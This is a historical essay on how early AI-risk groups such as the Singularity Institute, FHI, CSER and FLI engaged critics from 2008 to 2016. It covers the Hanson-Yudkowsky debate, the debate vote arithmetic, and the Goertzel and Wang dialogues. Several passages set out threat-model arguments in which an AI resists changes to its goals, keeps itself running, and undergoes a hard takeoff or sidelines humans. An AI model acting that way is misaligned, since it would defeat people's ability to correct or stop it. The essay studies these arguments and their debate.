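# How early AI risk organizations engaged hostile critics, 2008 to 2016, and what it changed

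## Who were the early AI risk organizations, and who opposed them?

Between about 2008 and 2016, four small organizations made most of the public case that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe. They were the Singularity Institute in California, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute near Boston. They focused on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Most AI researchers who heard the case did not believe it, and some critics inside and outside the field said publicly that it was wrong or that these were the wrong people to make it. The organizations responded through blogs, debates, published correspondence, academic papers, workshops, a closed conference, and eventually research funding.

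### The organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left high school to teach himself, founded the oldest of these organizations, the Singularity Institute, on 27 July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its declared mission at the time was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The Institute later shifted its emphasis from building such an AI to working out how anyone could build one safely, though Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not date the change. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and recruited through LessWrong, a web forum on rationality that Yudkowsky started in 2009. On 30 January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

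The Singularity Institute was tiny. In February 2011, its staff told Holden Karnofsky (2011), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that they spent about $500,000 a year. They had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The Singularity Institute (2011) reported having seven staff and roughly $500,000 in the bank by that December. No university backed it, and its staff were trying to publish in academic journals partly to gain some standing. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described it as the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. That was fair if "dedicated" meant working on nothing else.

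The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a wider brief and a more prestigious home. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who had just given the university more than £70 million. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the institute's share was enough to fund a few people for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early days. By his breakdown, 60% of its funding from 2005 to 2016 came through Martin's Oxford school, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Oxford gave the institute colleagues and conference rooms, but also steady pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize. AI was not its main topic at first. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009,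 and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014).

Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in November 2012. Its acting manager wrote nine months later, in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, that they had started without premises or long-term funding. Tallinn's seed donation paid the start-up costs, a humanities centre at the university hosted CSER, and Stephen Hawking joined its advisory board. Its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to its *About us* page.

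Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with the physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. FLI launched on 24 May 2014 in an auditorium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The actor Alan Alda moderated a panel that included the geneticist George Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek (Tegmark 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). Volunteers ran the institute at first, according to its *About us* page. Eight months after the launch, Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, announced a gift equal to about twenty years of the Singularity Institute's spending at its 2011 rate.

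### The argument they shared

One of the plainest short statements of the argument came from someone who rejected it. In May 2012 Karnofsky wrote out the Singularity Institute's reasoning as he understood it before criticizing it. With the parts that Bostrom and others supplied, it goes roughly like this:

1. Within perhaps 20 to 100 years, somebody may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.
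2. Designing AI is one of those tasks, so AGI could build better AI, which could build better AI still. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion"; later writers also called it a hard takeoff, or "foom".
3. The resulting system will probably pursue some goal, and being clever will not make the goal a good one. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008.
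5. The things people value are a tiny part of what a machine could aim at. Unless its makers take great care it will aim at something else, and by then nobody will be able to stop it.
6. So somebody has to work out in advance how to give a powerful AI goals that are good for people. The Institute's name for an AI with such goals was "Friendly AI".

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) says the main worry is that no one knows how to make a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences, and that whether good or bad people develop self-modifying AI first is secondary. So the Institute wanted to do research and encourage others to do it, and did not try to stop anybody.

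The argument depends heavily on the second step, and someone could accept every other step and still think the problem ordinary. If AI improves slowly, and in many places at once, people have chances to notice and correct a badly chosen goal, and the claim that nobody will be able to stop the system is much weaker.

The term "value alignment", meaning the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, largely replaced "Friendly AI" after 2014. *When was the term AI alignment coined* includes a MIRI recollection that Stuart Russell suggested the term. Russell's standard textbook with Peter Norvig had cited Yudkowsky since its 2009 edition. MIRI preferred "AI alignment" because it did not want people to mistake learning human values for the whole problem.

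### What the critics rejected

Hostile critics here are people who publicly rejected an organization's central claims or its fitness to pursue them. Their objections differed, so an answer to one could leave another entirely unaddressed.

Some critics rejected the forecast. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single AI system would quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Rees, years before he co-founded CSER, had placed the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil on or beyond "the visionary fringe". As Burden et al. recount, he compared belief in a coming singularity, the point at which technological progress outruns human understanding, to belief in the Rapture. These disputes were about how AI would develop, and in 2008 there was little evidence to settle them.

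Others accepted some of the danger but rejected the proposed remedy. The Institute's supporters liked to cite Kurzweil as an endorser, but Karnofsky had the impression that Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky himself proposed building software that shows people its best answer and leaves them to act on it. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science to be done in AI safety.

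Competence was a separate complaint. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky agreed that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk. He still declined to back the Institute because he saw no patents, commercial products or impressive publications to suggest that it had the right team, an objection that no argument about AI could have answered. He suggested that the staff prove themselves by selling something harmless, such as translation software. They were wary because knowledge useful for building AGI might bring the danger closer. This meant they had a reason under their own theory not to produce the evidence he wanted, which must have seemed convenient to outsiders.

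Still others thought the subject a distraction from nearer risks or from serious work, and many of them did not bother to argue. Sandberg remembers "sneers of derision" at several of FHI's topics. An early post on the GiveWell blog declined to endorse the Singularity Institute but called it a shame that so many people laughed off discussion of AI risk. FLI seems to have taken the charge of distraction seriously. When it announced its grants in July 2015, Tegmark said the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI" (quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, 2015).

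Few of the critics who got a serious answer were enemies. Hanson was a research associate of FHI and shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky. Ben Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, when he led work on an AGI project called OpenCog, and he later criticized the Institute's central claim in public. Thiel kept giving money although, as far as Karnofsky could tell from Thiel's talks, he wanted faster innovation. Karnofsky showed the Institute's director a draft of his critique before publishing it, and wrote that he did not mean to hurt the organization. These people had already read the material and had some reason to be civil, so they are not representative of the AI researchers who read a paragraph and dismissed it.

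### A timeline of the engagements

Most of these dates come from Timelines; the date of the Puerto Rico meeting is from the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* page.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias |
| February 2011 | Karnofsky interviews Singularity Institute staff |
| May–June 2011 | Karnofsky and Tallinn correspond about the Institute's work; the exchange goes to GiveWell's mailing list in July |
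| 2011 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate again, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his critique; the Institute's leaders reply by September |
| December 2012 | FHI hosts a conference of AGI researchers in Oxford, then one on AGI's impacts |
| 2013–2014 | MIRI conducts 75 conversations, many of them interviews with experts |
| October 2013 and January 2014 | MIRI staff meet Karnofsky to discuss strategy |
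| Summer 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI brings AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico |
| July 2015 | FLI announces grants to 37 research teams |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, gives MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research |

### What an engagement could change, and how anyone would know

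An engagement is any deliberate attempt to answer, question, meet, debate or fund people who disagree. Of the five results to look for, changing the critic's mind is the most obvious but may be the least likely.

Readers of a public dispute can change their minds even when neither side does, and they can become more critical of the organization. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2012 post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one LessWrong reader wrote that Karnofsky was the kind of person the Institute desperately needed to hire. Another noticed that the Institute's staff had overlooked standard advice on running a nonprofit, and wondered whether they had also overlooked basics in their disagreements with mainstream AI researchers.

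The argument can improve even if nobody is persuaded. Karnofsky complained that the Institute's case was too vague to rebut properly, since he could think of many possible replies and had no idea which the Institute would defend. Committing to one would be progress for the Institute, even if he then rejected it.

The organization can change its management or its choice of work, whether or not it gives up any belief about AI. The wider field can change too. Sandberg says FHI members began attending and publishing at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted the subject was scientific, and he thinks their participation helped make technical safety work respectable. Any of these changes can also be for the worse, since a clumsy reply can harden a critic's opposition or embarrass a supporter.

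The evidence has serious gaps, and the AI risk side kept most of the archives. MIRI published the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky as an ebook, and the GiveWell critique appeared on LessWrong, where MIRI recruited. Sandberg warns at the start of his history of FHI that it will be neither unbiased nor complete. Conversations that nobody thought worth saving have left little trace, and they may well be the ones that went badly.

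The evidence for why people changed their minds is mostly their own accounts or, less reliably, other people's. Staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none and became a donor. The story may be true, but the staff had received his money and were talking to a charity evaluator who had just asked about their endorsements.

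There is also no comparison group to show what the Singularity Institute would have done without GiveWell's May 2012 critique. The institute had appointed a new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, in November 2011, and Karnofsky said in the critique that the new leadership was already working on some of his complaints. The reforms that followed may have happened anyway.

Meanwhile, from 2012, deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, produced systems that performed well at image recognition, then played most Atari games at human level, then defeated a champion at Go. Burden et al. credit both this progress and Bostrom's book with drawing talent and funding into safety research after 2014. An AI researcher who grew more worried in 2015 could have been reacting to the book, the new results, the Puerto Rico meeting or the $10 million in prospective grants, all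 of which came within about a year.

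## Did public debates change Robin Hanson's mind or the audience's?

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv, a website of recorded conversations, and it went badly. Horgan later explained in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated trends in computing power far into the future. Yudkowsky thought that such graphs could not predict when AI would arrive, because the obstacle was software, and that it was false to tell people things were on course to turn out well. One reader who considered Horgan a sloppy thinker told Yudkowsky that Horgan had still got the better of him. In a second interview years later, Horgan found Yudkowsky "funny, fresh, provocative" but still counted his beliefs among the preposterous things that smart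 people believe.

Hanson was much better placed to understand what he was rejecting. He and Yudkowsky had already discussed the subject at a conference in Oxford. According to Yudkowsky, both also believed that two honest reasoners who know each other's opinions should not keep disagreeing. Of all the critics, Hanson should therefore have been the most likely to change his mind in a public debate.

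### The two cases in 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky first debated on their shared blog in June 2008 and did most of their arguing that November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, with contributions from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller.

Early on, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed about. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

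Hanson argued from the history of growth, in which he saw long periods of steady growth and a few rare jumps to a faster rate. The jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, another jump would be well overdue within a century. It would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. But he did not expect one project to capture the gains. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form of life, whereas farming and industry left competitors much more equal. He attributed the difference mainly to leaks of information, partly because people had come to share more standards, and he found this encouraging.

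Hanson also used the example of UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should believe that a small team of AI minds could do the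 same thing.

Yudkowsky found it flabbergasting that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. His argument started from optimization, by which he meant the ability to hit a very small target in a large space of possibilities, such as the few arrangements of car parts that make a working car. Natural selection can do this, and human minds can do it much faster. In both cases, he said, the process stays almost fixed while its products improve. Natural selection did not get any better by producing cats, and scientists build on each other's discoveries with much the same brains as the first farmers had. Occasionally an invention does improve the process itself, as sex did for evolution and writing did for people, and progress then speeds up.

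An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no fixed part, so each improvement could make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, dx/dt = c, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, dx/dt = cx, the distance grows exponentially. He expected that an AI too weak to understand its own design would get nowhere, while one just strong enough would improve very fast.

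He later gave a more extreme version, in which the researchers who improve computers are themselves software running on those computers. His naive equation for computing power was dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite time C, though he expected real growth to follow that curve only for as long as ordinary hardware progress would have lasted. Hanson was unimpressed by this kind of mathematics because anyone can pick two things that speed each other up, leave out diminishing returns, and get growth that accelerates to infinity. He said that dozens of factors usually grow together and add up to ordinary exponential growth.

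Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the optimizing process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three increases in growth looked about equally large. Writing could not have caused farming either, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers. The test was fair, and there were few other ways to test the theory. Yudkowsky admitted that before he talked to Hanson, it had never occurred to him that his view should make quantitative predictions. He thought it could support only loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up if engineers thought a million times faster. He considered past cases a good guide to similar problems, but thought self-improving AI was unlike any of them.

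### Where they got stuck

By 7 December Hanson had decided that the main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. He divided an AI system into its architecture (the basic design) and its content (the many small pieces of knowledge it has picked up). He argued that if AI advances mostly by adding content, and developers share standards and copy from each other, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any firm getting far ahead. One project could get far ahead only by finding a long series of powerful architectural insights. Hanson said that even twenty insights that each doubled its power, multiplying it by about a million in total, would be nowhere near enough. He reckoned that to take over, an AI would have to outmatch a world of roughly ten billion people. That would take about 33 doublings from the ability of one person,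 and he assumed the AI would start far lower.

Yudkowsky thought this arithmetic left out the important thing, which was that ability does not simply add up across minds. He argued that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and that ten thousand researchers working for a year cannot do what a hundred can do in a century. He complained that Hanson's models treated AIs as black boxes, much like people but cheaper to make, and did not cover what would happen if someone opened the box and redesigned the contents. He did take the question of insights seriously, and described exhausting himself on a walk trying to work out why he believed that much of the AI problem would depend on a few large insights.

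Yudkowsky also pointed out that AIs could all keep pace with each other and still leave humans far behind. He asked what would stop them from agreeing to cut slow, defenseless people out of the system. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves and would not want to threaten those institutions. Hanson's case on locality did little to answer this objection, because someone could accept all of it and still expect a catastrophe. His reassurance depended on a separate claim about institutions, which economic history supports less directly.

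Both men conceded some points. Hanson accepted a 25% to 50% chance that the historical pattern would not roughly continue. Yudkowsky agreed that untested abstractions often fail, though he did not think this justified ignoring underlying mechanisms. He also said his argument would hold even if takeoff lasted two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if people could see such an AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

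Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed his conclusion. In the final exchange, Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky's work on plans for a powerful AI and objected only to people overrating the scenario and neglecting others. He had already listed the need for such work as common ground in November, so this was not a change of mind. By then Hanson had complained that the discussion was taking more time than he had, and Yudkowsky had written that he felt "burned" and doubted they would finish.

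The argument did become clearer. Hanson had asked for the best presentation of the fast-takeoff case so that he could criticize it. When none came, he wrote one himself and asked Yudkowsky whether it was close enough. Yudkowsky's first reply was so compressed that he apologized in case it made no sense. By 11 December he had posted a plain list of his positions without the justifications, which he said went greatly against his grain. When a reader asked for a summary of his views in 2011, another reader answered with the title of that post.

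### What the votes can show

The Jane Street debate of June 2011 was a private event at which the audience voted. The motion compared an intelligence explosion with the farming and industrial revolutions and held that its first movers would quickly control a much larger share of their new world. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Hanson (2011) reported the motion and the votes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. He also gave the votes from his earlier debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. The Munk Debate on AI risk, held in Canada in June 2023, is a later debate for comparison.

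| Debate | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Hanson | Caplan 42, Hanson 10 | Caplan 25, Hanson 20 |
| Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2011 | Yudkowsky 45, Hanson 40 | Yudkowsky 32, Hanson 33 |
| Munk Debate, 2023 | 67% see an existential threat, 33% do not | 61% see an existential threat, 39% do not |

Hanson was right to put the word "won" in quotation marks. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky lost 13 votes and Hanson lost 7. The total fell by the same 20 votes, from 85 to 65, so the result could have come about without either man persuading a single listener.

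Some people may still have changed their minds. If everyone who voted afterwards had also voted before, the totals are consistent with anything from a net seven people moving from Hanson's side to Yudkowsky's to a net 13 moving the other way. The first would be true if all 20 people who didn't vote again had started on Yudkowsky's side, and the second if all 20 had started on Hanson's.

What happened to those 20 people matters more than who won. A commenter on Hanson's post reported that they were described in the recording as newly undecided. If so, nearly a quarter of the voters became undecided, which would be a real effect of the debate, although neither speaker was aiming for it. Another commenter guessed that many had never heard the other side's arguments. If the missing voters instead went home early, their absence probably means little.

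The vote in the Caplan debate is better evidence of persuasion. The number of votes cast fell by only seven, and Hanson's total rose from 10 to 20. People leaving the room cannot explain that rise, because at least ten people must have voted for him who had not done so before.

Some of the listeners' explanations for Hanson's showing at Jane Street had little to do with AI. He summarized Yudkowsky's points before answering them, while Yudkowsky covered more than some people could follow. One listener noticed that Hanson was much louder on the recording, probably because of where the microphone was. Another, who had spent at least 20 hours reading the 2008 debate, wondered whether anyone could usefully argue about the subject in 90 minutes.

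At the Munk Debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and FLI's Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. Nobody can repeat the Jane Street arithmetic without knowing how many people replied, but a small difference in response rates could explain the result. If people who saw a threat were about three-quarters as likely to answer the email as people who did not, their share would fall from 67% to 61% without anyone changing sides. But a show of hands among the people visible behind the stage looked close to a tie, so some opinions may have changed.

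Hanson explained his two wins by saying that contrarians usually win such debates. A speaker who starts with few supporters has more people left to persuade, and many of them may never have heard the case made well. This explanation fits the Caplan debate and perhaps the Munk Debate, but it fits the Jane Street debate poorly because nearly half of the voters there already agreed with Hanson.

### What the exchange produced

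MIRI's 2013 e-book is more than 700 pages long. It includes a transcript of the Jane Street debate and a summary of the whole dispute by Kaj Sotala, who also wrote about AI risk. The summary, which is more than 50 pages long, was useful because few people were going to read several dozen blog posts in order. The last and longest item is Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a technical report of about 150 pages on how fast a self-improving AI would gain ability.

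Yudkowsky told Horgan that the central question was whether each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to a larger or smaller one. Suppose that an AI makes an improvement of size d, and that being smarter lets it find another of size kd, then one of size k²d, and so on. If k is below 1, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds d/(1 − k), which is twice the first improvement when k is 0.5. If k stays above 1 for long enough, each gain is larger than the one before and the AI reaches superintelligence.

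He thought existing evidence gave some indication of which was more likely. Chess programs did not run into diminishing returns once they passed the human level. Human brains are not exponentially larger than chimpanzee brains. Mutations with very small benefits do not spread through a whole population, so the changes that turned an ape's brain into a human one must have continued to bring substantial benefits.

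This addresses Hanson's December 2008 question about whether natural selection had ever stumbled on a dense series of powerful insights about architecture, and his complaint that Yudkowsky's mathematics ignored diminishing returns. But the evidence from brains and chess doesn't settle whether the takeoff would be local. k could be above 1 for a whole industry whose firms copy from each other, and then the industry would take off together, roughly as Hanson imagined. Yudkowsky described the report to Horgan as informal and "unfortunately probably still the best source out there".

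### What each of them said later

In 2021 Yudkowsky revisited the debate in a published conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake and blamed it partly on the audience. So many people were agreeing with Hanson that he concentrated on the strongest argument for overcoming Hanson's objections. He failed to consider that Hanson might be wrong for a duller reason. AI could become powerful quickly without improving itself, because developers could make progress on a problem by putting 10,000 of Google's specialized chips to work on it.

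The posts from 2008 suggest that the audience was not the only cause. Yudkowsky wrote then that intelligence was mostly architecture, and architecture mostly deep insights. He also mocked people who imagined "hitting the AI problem with a really big rock", by which he meant a huge quantity of money, facts or computing power that would spare them from understanding intelligence. Ten thousand chips would fit that description. He did allow that some brute-force methods would work eventually, but he does not seem to have taken scale seriously and then dropped it for the sake of the debate.

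Still, Yudkowsky said that arguing with Hanson for years had a drawback. His public case came to focus on the point where Hanson had got stuck, and people came to think that point was the center of everything Yudkowsky believed. He told Ngo that he had always meant self-improvement as a way for an already capable AI to go much further, never as the way AI would reach the human level. He still expected a sufficiently smart AI to improve itself explosively if people lost control of it. When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky agreed that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it assumes that nothing else will matter more. He credited the deep learning revolution and AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself board games, with changing his mind.

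Hanson still rejects the high estimates of risk. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by someone who had long sided with Yudkowsky, quotes the opening of his 2023 restatement of his case. Hanson now expected the next jump in economic growth within the next few centuries. He thought the transition would last roughly a decade and leave the economy doubling every few months or faster. In 2008 he had spoken of a transition of a few years at most and a doubling time of a week to a month, so his forecast had slowed and moved further from Yudkowsky's. He considered a decade plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch an AI with bad goals. He also thought it odd that people were raising the alarm over chatbots, which were especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that they feared.

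In 2024 Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's worries, debated Hanson, hoping to produce the authoritative sequel to the 2008 debate. He prepared by practicing Hanson's side until he could argue it himself, but found that this was not quite enough. In *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira described Hanson's position as a reinforced lattice of claims, in which Hanson answered a question about one belief with a study supporting another.

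## What came of written dialogues with AI researchers who disagreed?

Ben Goertzel had more at stake than Robin Hanson in the argument over AI risk. He was trying to build AGI, and some of the Singularity Institute's supporters believed that if he succeeded he would probably kill everyone. When he described his project on his blog in 2010, they told him so in the comments. One compared going ahead without complete certainty about safety to committing the Holocaust. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published that October, Goertzel (2010) explained why he was going ahead anyway.

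### Goertzel's case against the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel knew the Institute well. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he recalled that Yudkowsky came to his New York company, Webmind, in 2000 to ask the staff to think about stopping. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. In 2008 the Institute and another of Goertzel's companies, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog. According to the full text of his 2010 essay, which the think tank IEET also published, his post as the Institute's director of research covered only OpenCog. He gave up the title after a change of leadership, once the Institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. He stayed on as an adviser and still enjoyed speaking at the Singularity Summits.

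The Scary Idea was Goertzel's name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, and objected only to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the claim, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
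2. Human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly turn into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the hard takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

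Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted all four premises. He found the first plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He doubted the second, because human values had changed over time and already took many forms, which made them look fairly robust. He thought the third, a hard takeoff, was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how probable the fourth was, because he thought it would depend on features of AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early versions.

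Goertzel's plan depended on his answer to the third premise. He wanted to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and then let humanity decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. The plan is sensible if the early systems are safe to experiment on. Someone who expects a hard takeoff to start from an artificial toddler would consider the experiment itself the danger, as Goertzel acknowledged. He stated as an opinion that he expected gradual progress, with no more argument than he had found in the Institute's writings.

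He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof that a system will pursue some goal is useful only if people can state the goal precisely, and nobody knew how to define "safety" or "Friendliness" mathematically. Any proof about a physical machine would also rest on current physics, which might be wrong. He strongly suspected that a highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power for anyone to build it.

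### The replies on Less Wrong

Goertzel had promised to revise the essay if somebody sent him a link to a clear argument. On Less Wrong, one reader found it odd that he had needed to reconstruct the argument, since his version matched what they had been reading on the site. Another answered that a single link would prove Goertzel wrong, and that if nobody had one, the Institute should make writing the document a priority. The closest candidates were a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky and his plain list of positions from December 2008, "What I Think, If Not Why". The person who suggested them admitted that the list's title showed why it was not what Goertzel wanted. By October 31, one reader had concluded that no such document existed. Karnofsky made a similar complaint in 2012.

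Some of the replies were substantive. Yudkowsky had called disaster "the default case", and one reader suspected him of choosing the phrase to avoid giving a probability that critics could attack. Another defended the phrase, arguing that untested software nearly always has bugs, so an untested self-improving AI would probably have some in the part meant to keep people alive. A skeptic asked why the machine couldn't fix its own bugs, and the answer was that it would not want to fix a mistake in its goals.

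Readers also argued about whether a powerful AGI would gain from cooperating with people. One brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still benefit from trade. Others pointed out that the principle compares trading with people to leaving them alone, while an AGI might also be able to take people apart and use the material to make something more productive.

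Another reader raised a problem for the Institute that Goertzel had not. Too little rigor would lead to disaster, but too much would let a less careful team finish first. The reader complained that the Institute's supporters talked about the probability of success and ignored how long it would take.

### Muehlhauser's experiment with agreement

In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new director, began exchanging letters with AGI researchers for publication. *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists Goertzel, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard as the participants. (Alexander Kruel, a Less Wrong reader, put his own questions to AI experts separately.) Muehlhauser started each exchange with statements that both sides accepted, then looked for where they disagreed. All three researchers accepted, with small changes of wording, that AGI was likely this century, that it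 might be an existential risk, and that a good outcome would take careful effort, which was much more than most AI researchers would have accepted.

He chose people like these because, as he told Hibbard, he believed that a few individuals were doing the most promising work on AGI. If he could change some of their minds, he might delay the key insights by years or decades. He gave the example of Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. None of the three agreed to slow down.

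*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) began with the shared list but took a long time to reach AI. The two men spent January on probability theory, consciousness and extrasensory perception, which Goertzel suspected was real. In March, Goertzel said that Institute staff would often tell him that AGI without a theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, citing the point about random minds. When he replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, he said, they would retreat to saying that the risk was above zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

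Muehlhauser said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he ended up believing once he had worked through the arguments formally. The most useful result of the series was probably that the head of the Institute accepted Goertzel's main complaint about the Institute, seventeen months after Goertzel's essay.

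They made less progress on the substance. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, April 2012) discusses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Goertzel said intelligence might in principle go with almost any goal, but he cared only about what was likely. He proposed an "interdependency thesis", that intelligence and goals are closely related in practice, and guessed that a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would end up doing something less idiotic. Muehlhauser asked why a system would decide that its own final goal was stupid. Goertzel replied that thinking of a superhuman mind as an optimizer was like a dog thinking of a person as an "eating and mating power".

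Goertzel was right that showing something is possible doesn't show how likely it is. But his thesis doesn't specify which goals go with high intelligence, so even if it is true, it gives no particular reason to expect kindness.

Muehlhauser stopped on 1 May, saying they had reached diminishing returns. In his final reply, Goertzel said that both of them held strong intuitions but could argue only for much weaker claims. In his view, the Institute could show only that superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone, and he could show only that OpenCog might plausibly turn out benevolent. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but rarely enough to get someone else's banned.

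### Wang on whether goals can stay fixed

Pei Wang taught at Temple University, edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and was developing an AGI system called NARS. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Muehlhauser asked him whether the world should speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities, so that safe AGI would come first. Wang said this was wrong. He added that AGI researchers "have not bothered to criticize" Yudkowsky's approach.

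Wang and Muehlhauser first had to clarify what they meant by intelligence. Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Muehlhauser defined it as the ability to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, which he thought covered both Wang's systems and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Wang did not count AIXI as intelligent, because it never has to cope with limits. He thought most of the Institute's conclusions were about systems of that type and had almost no bearing on NARS, his own system.

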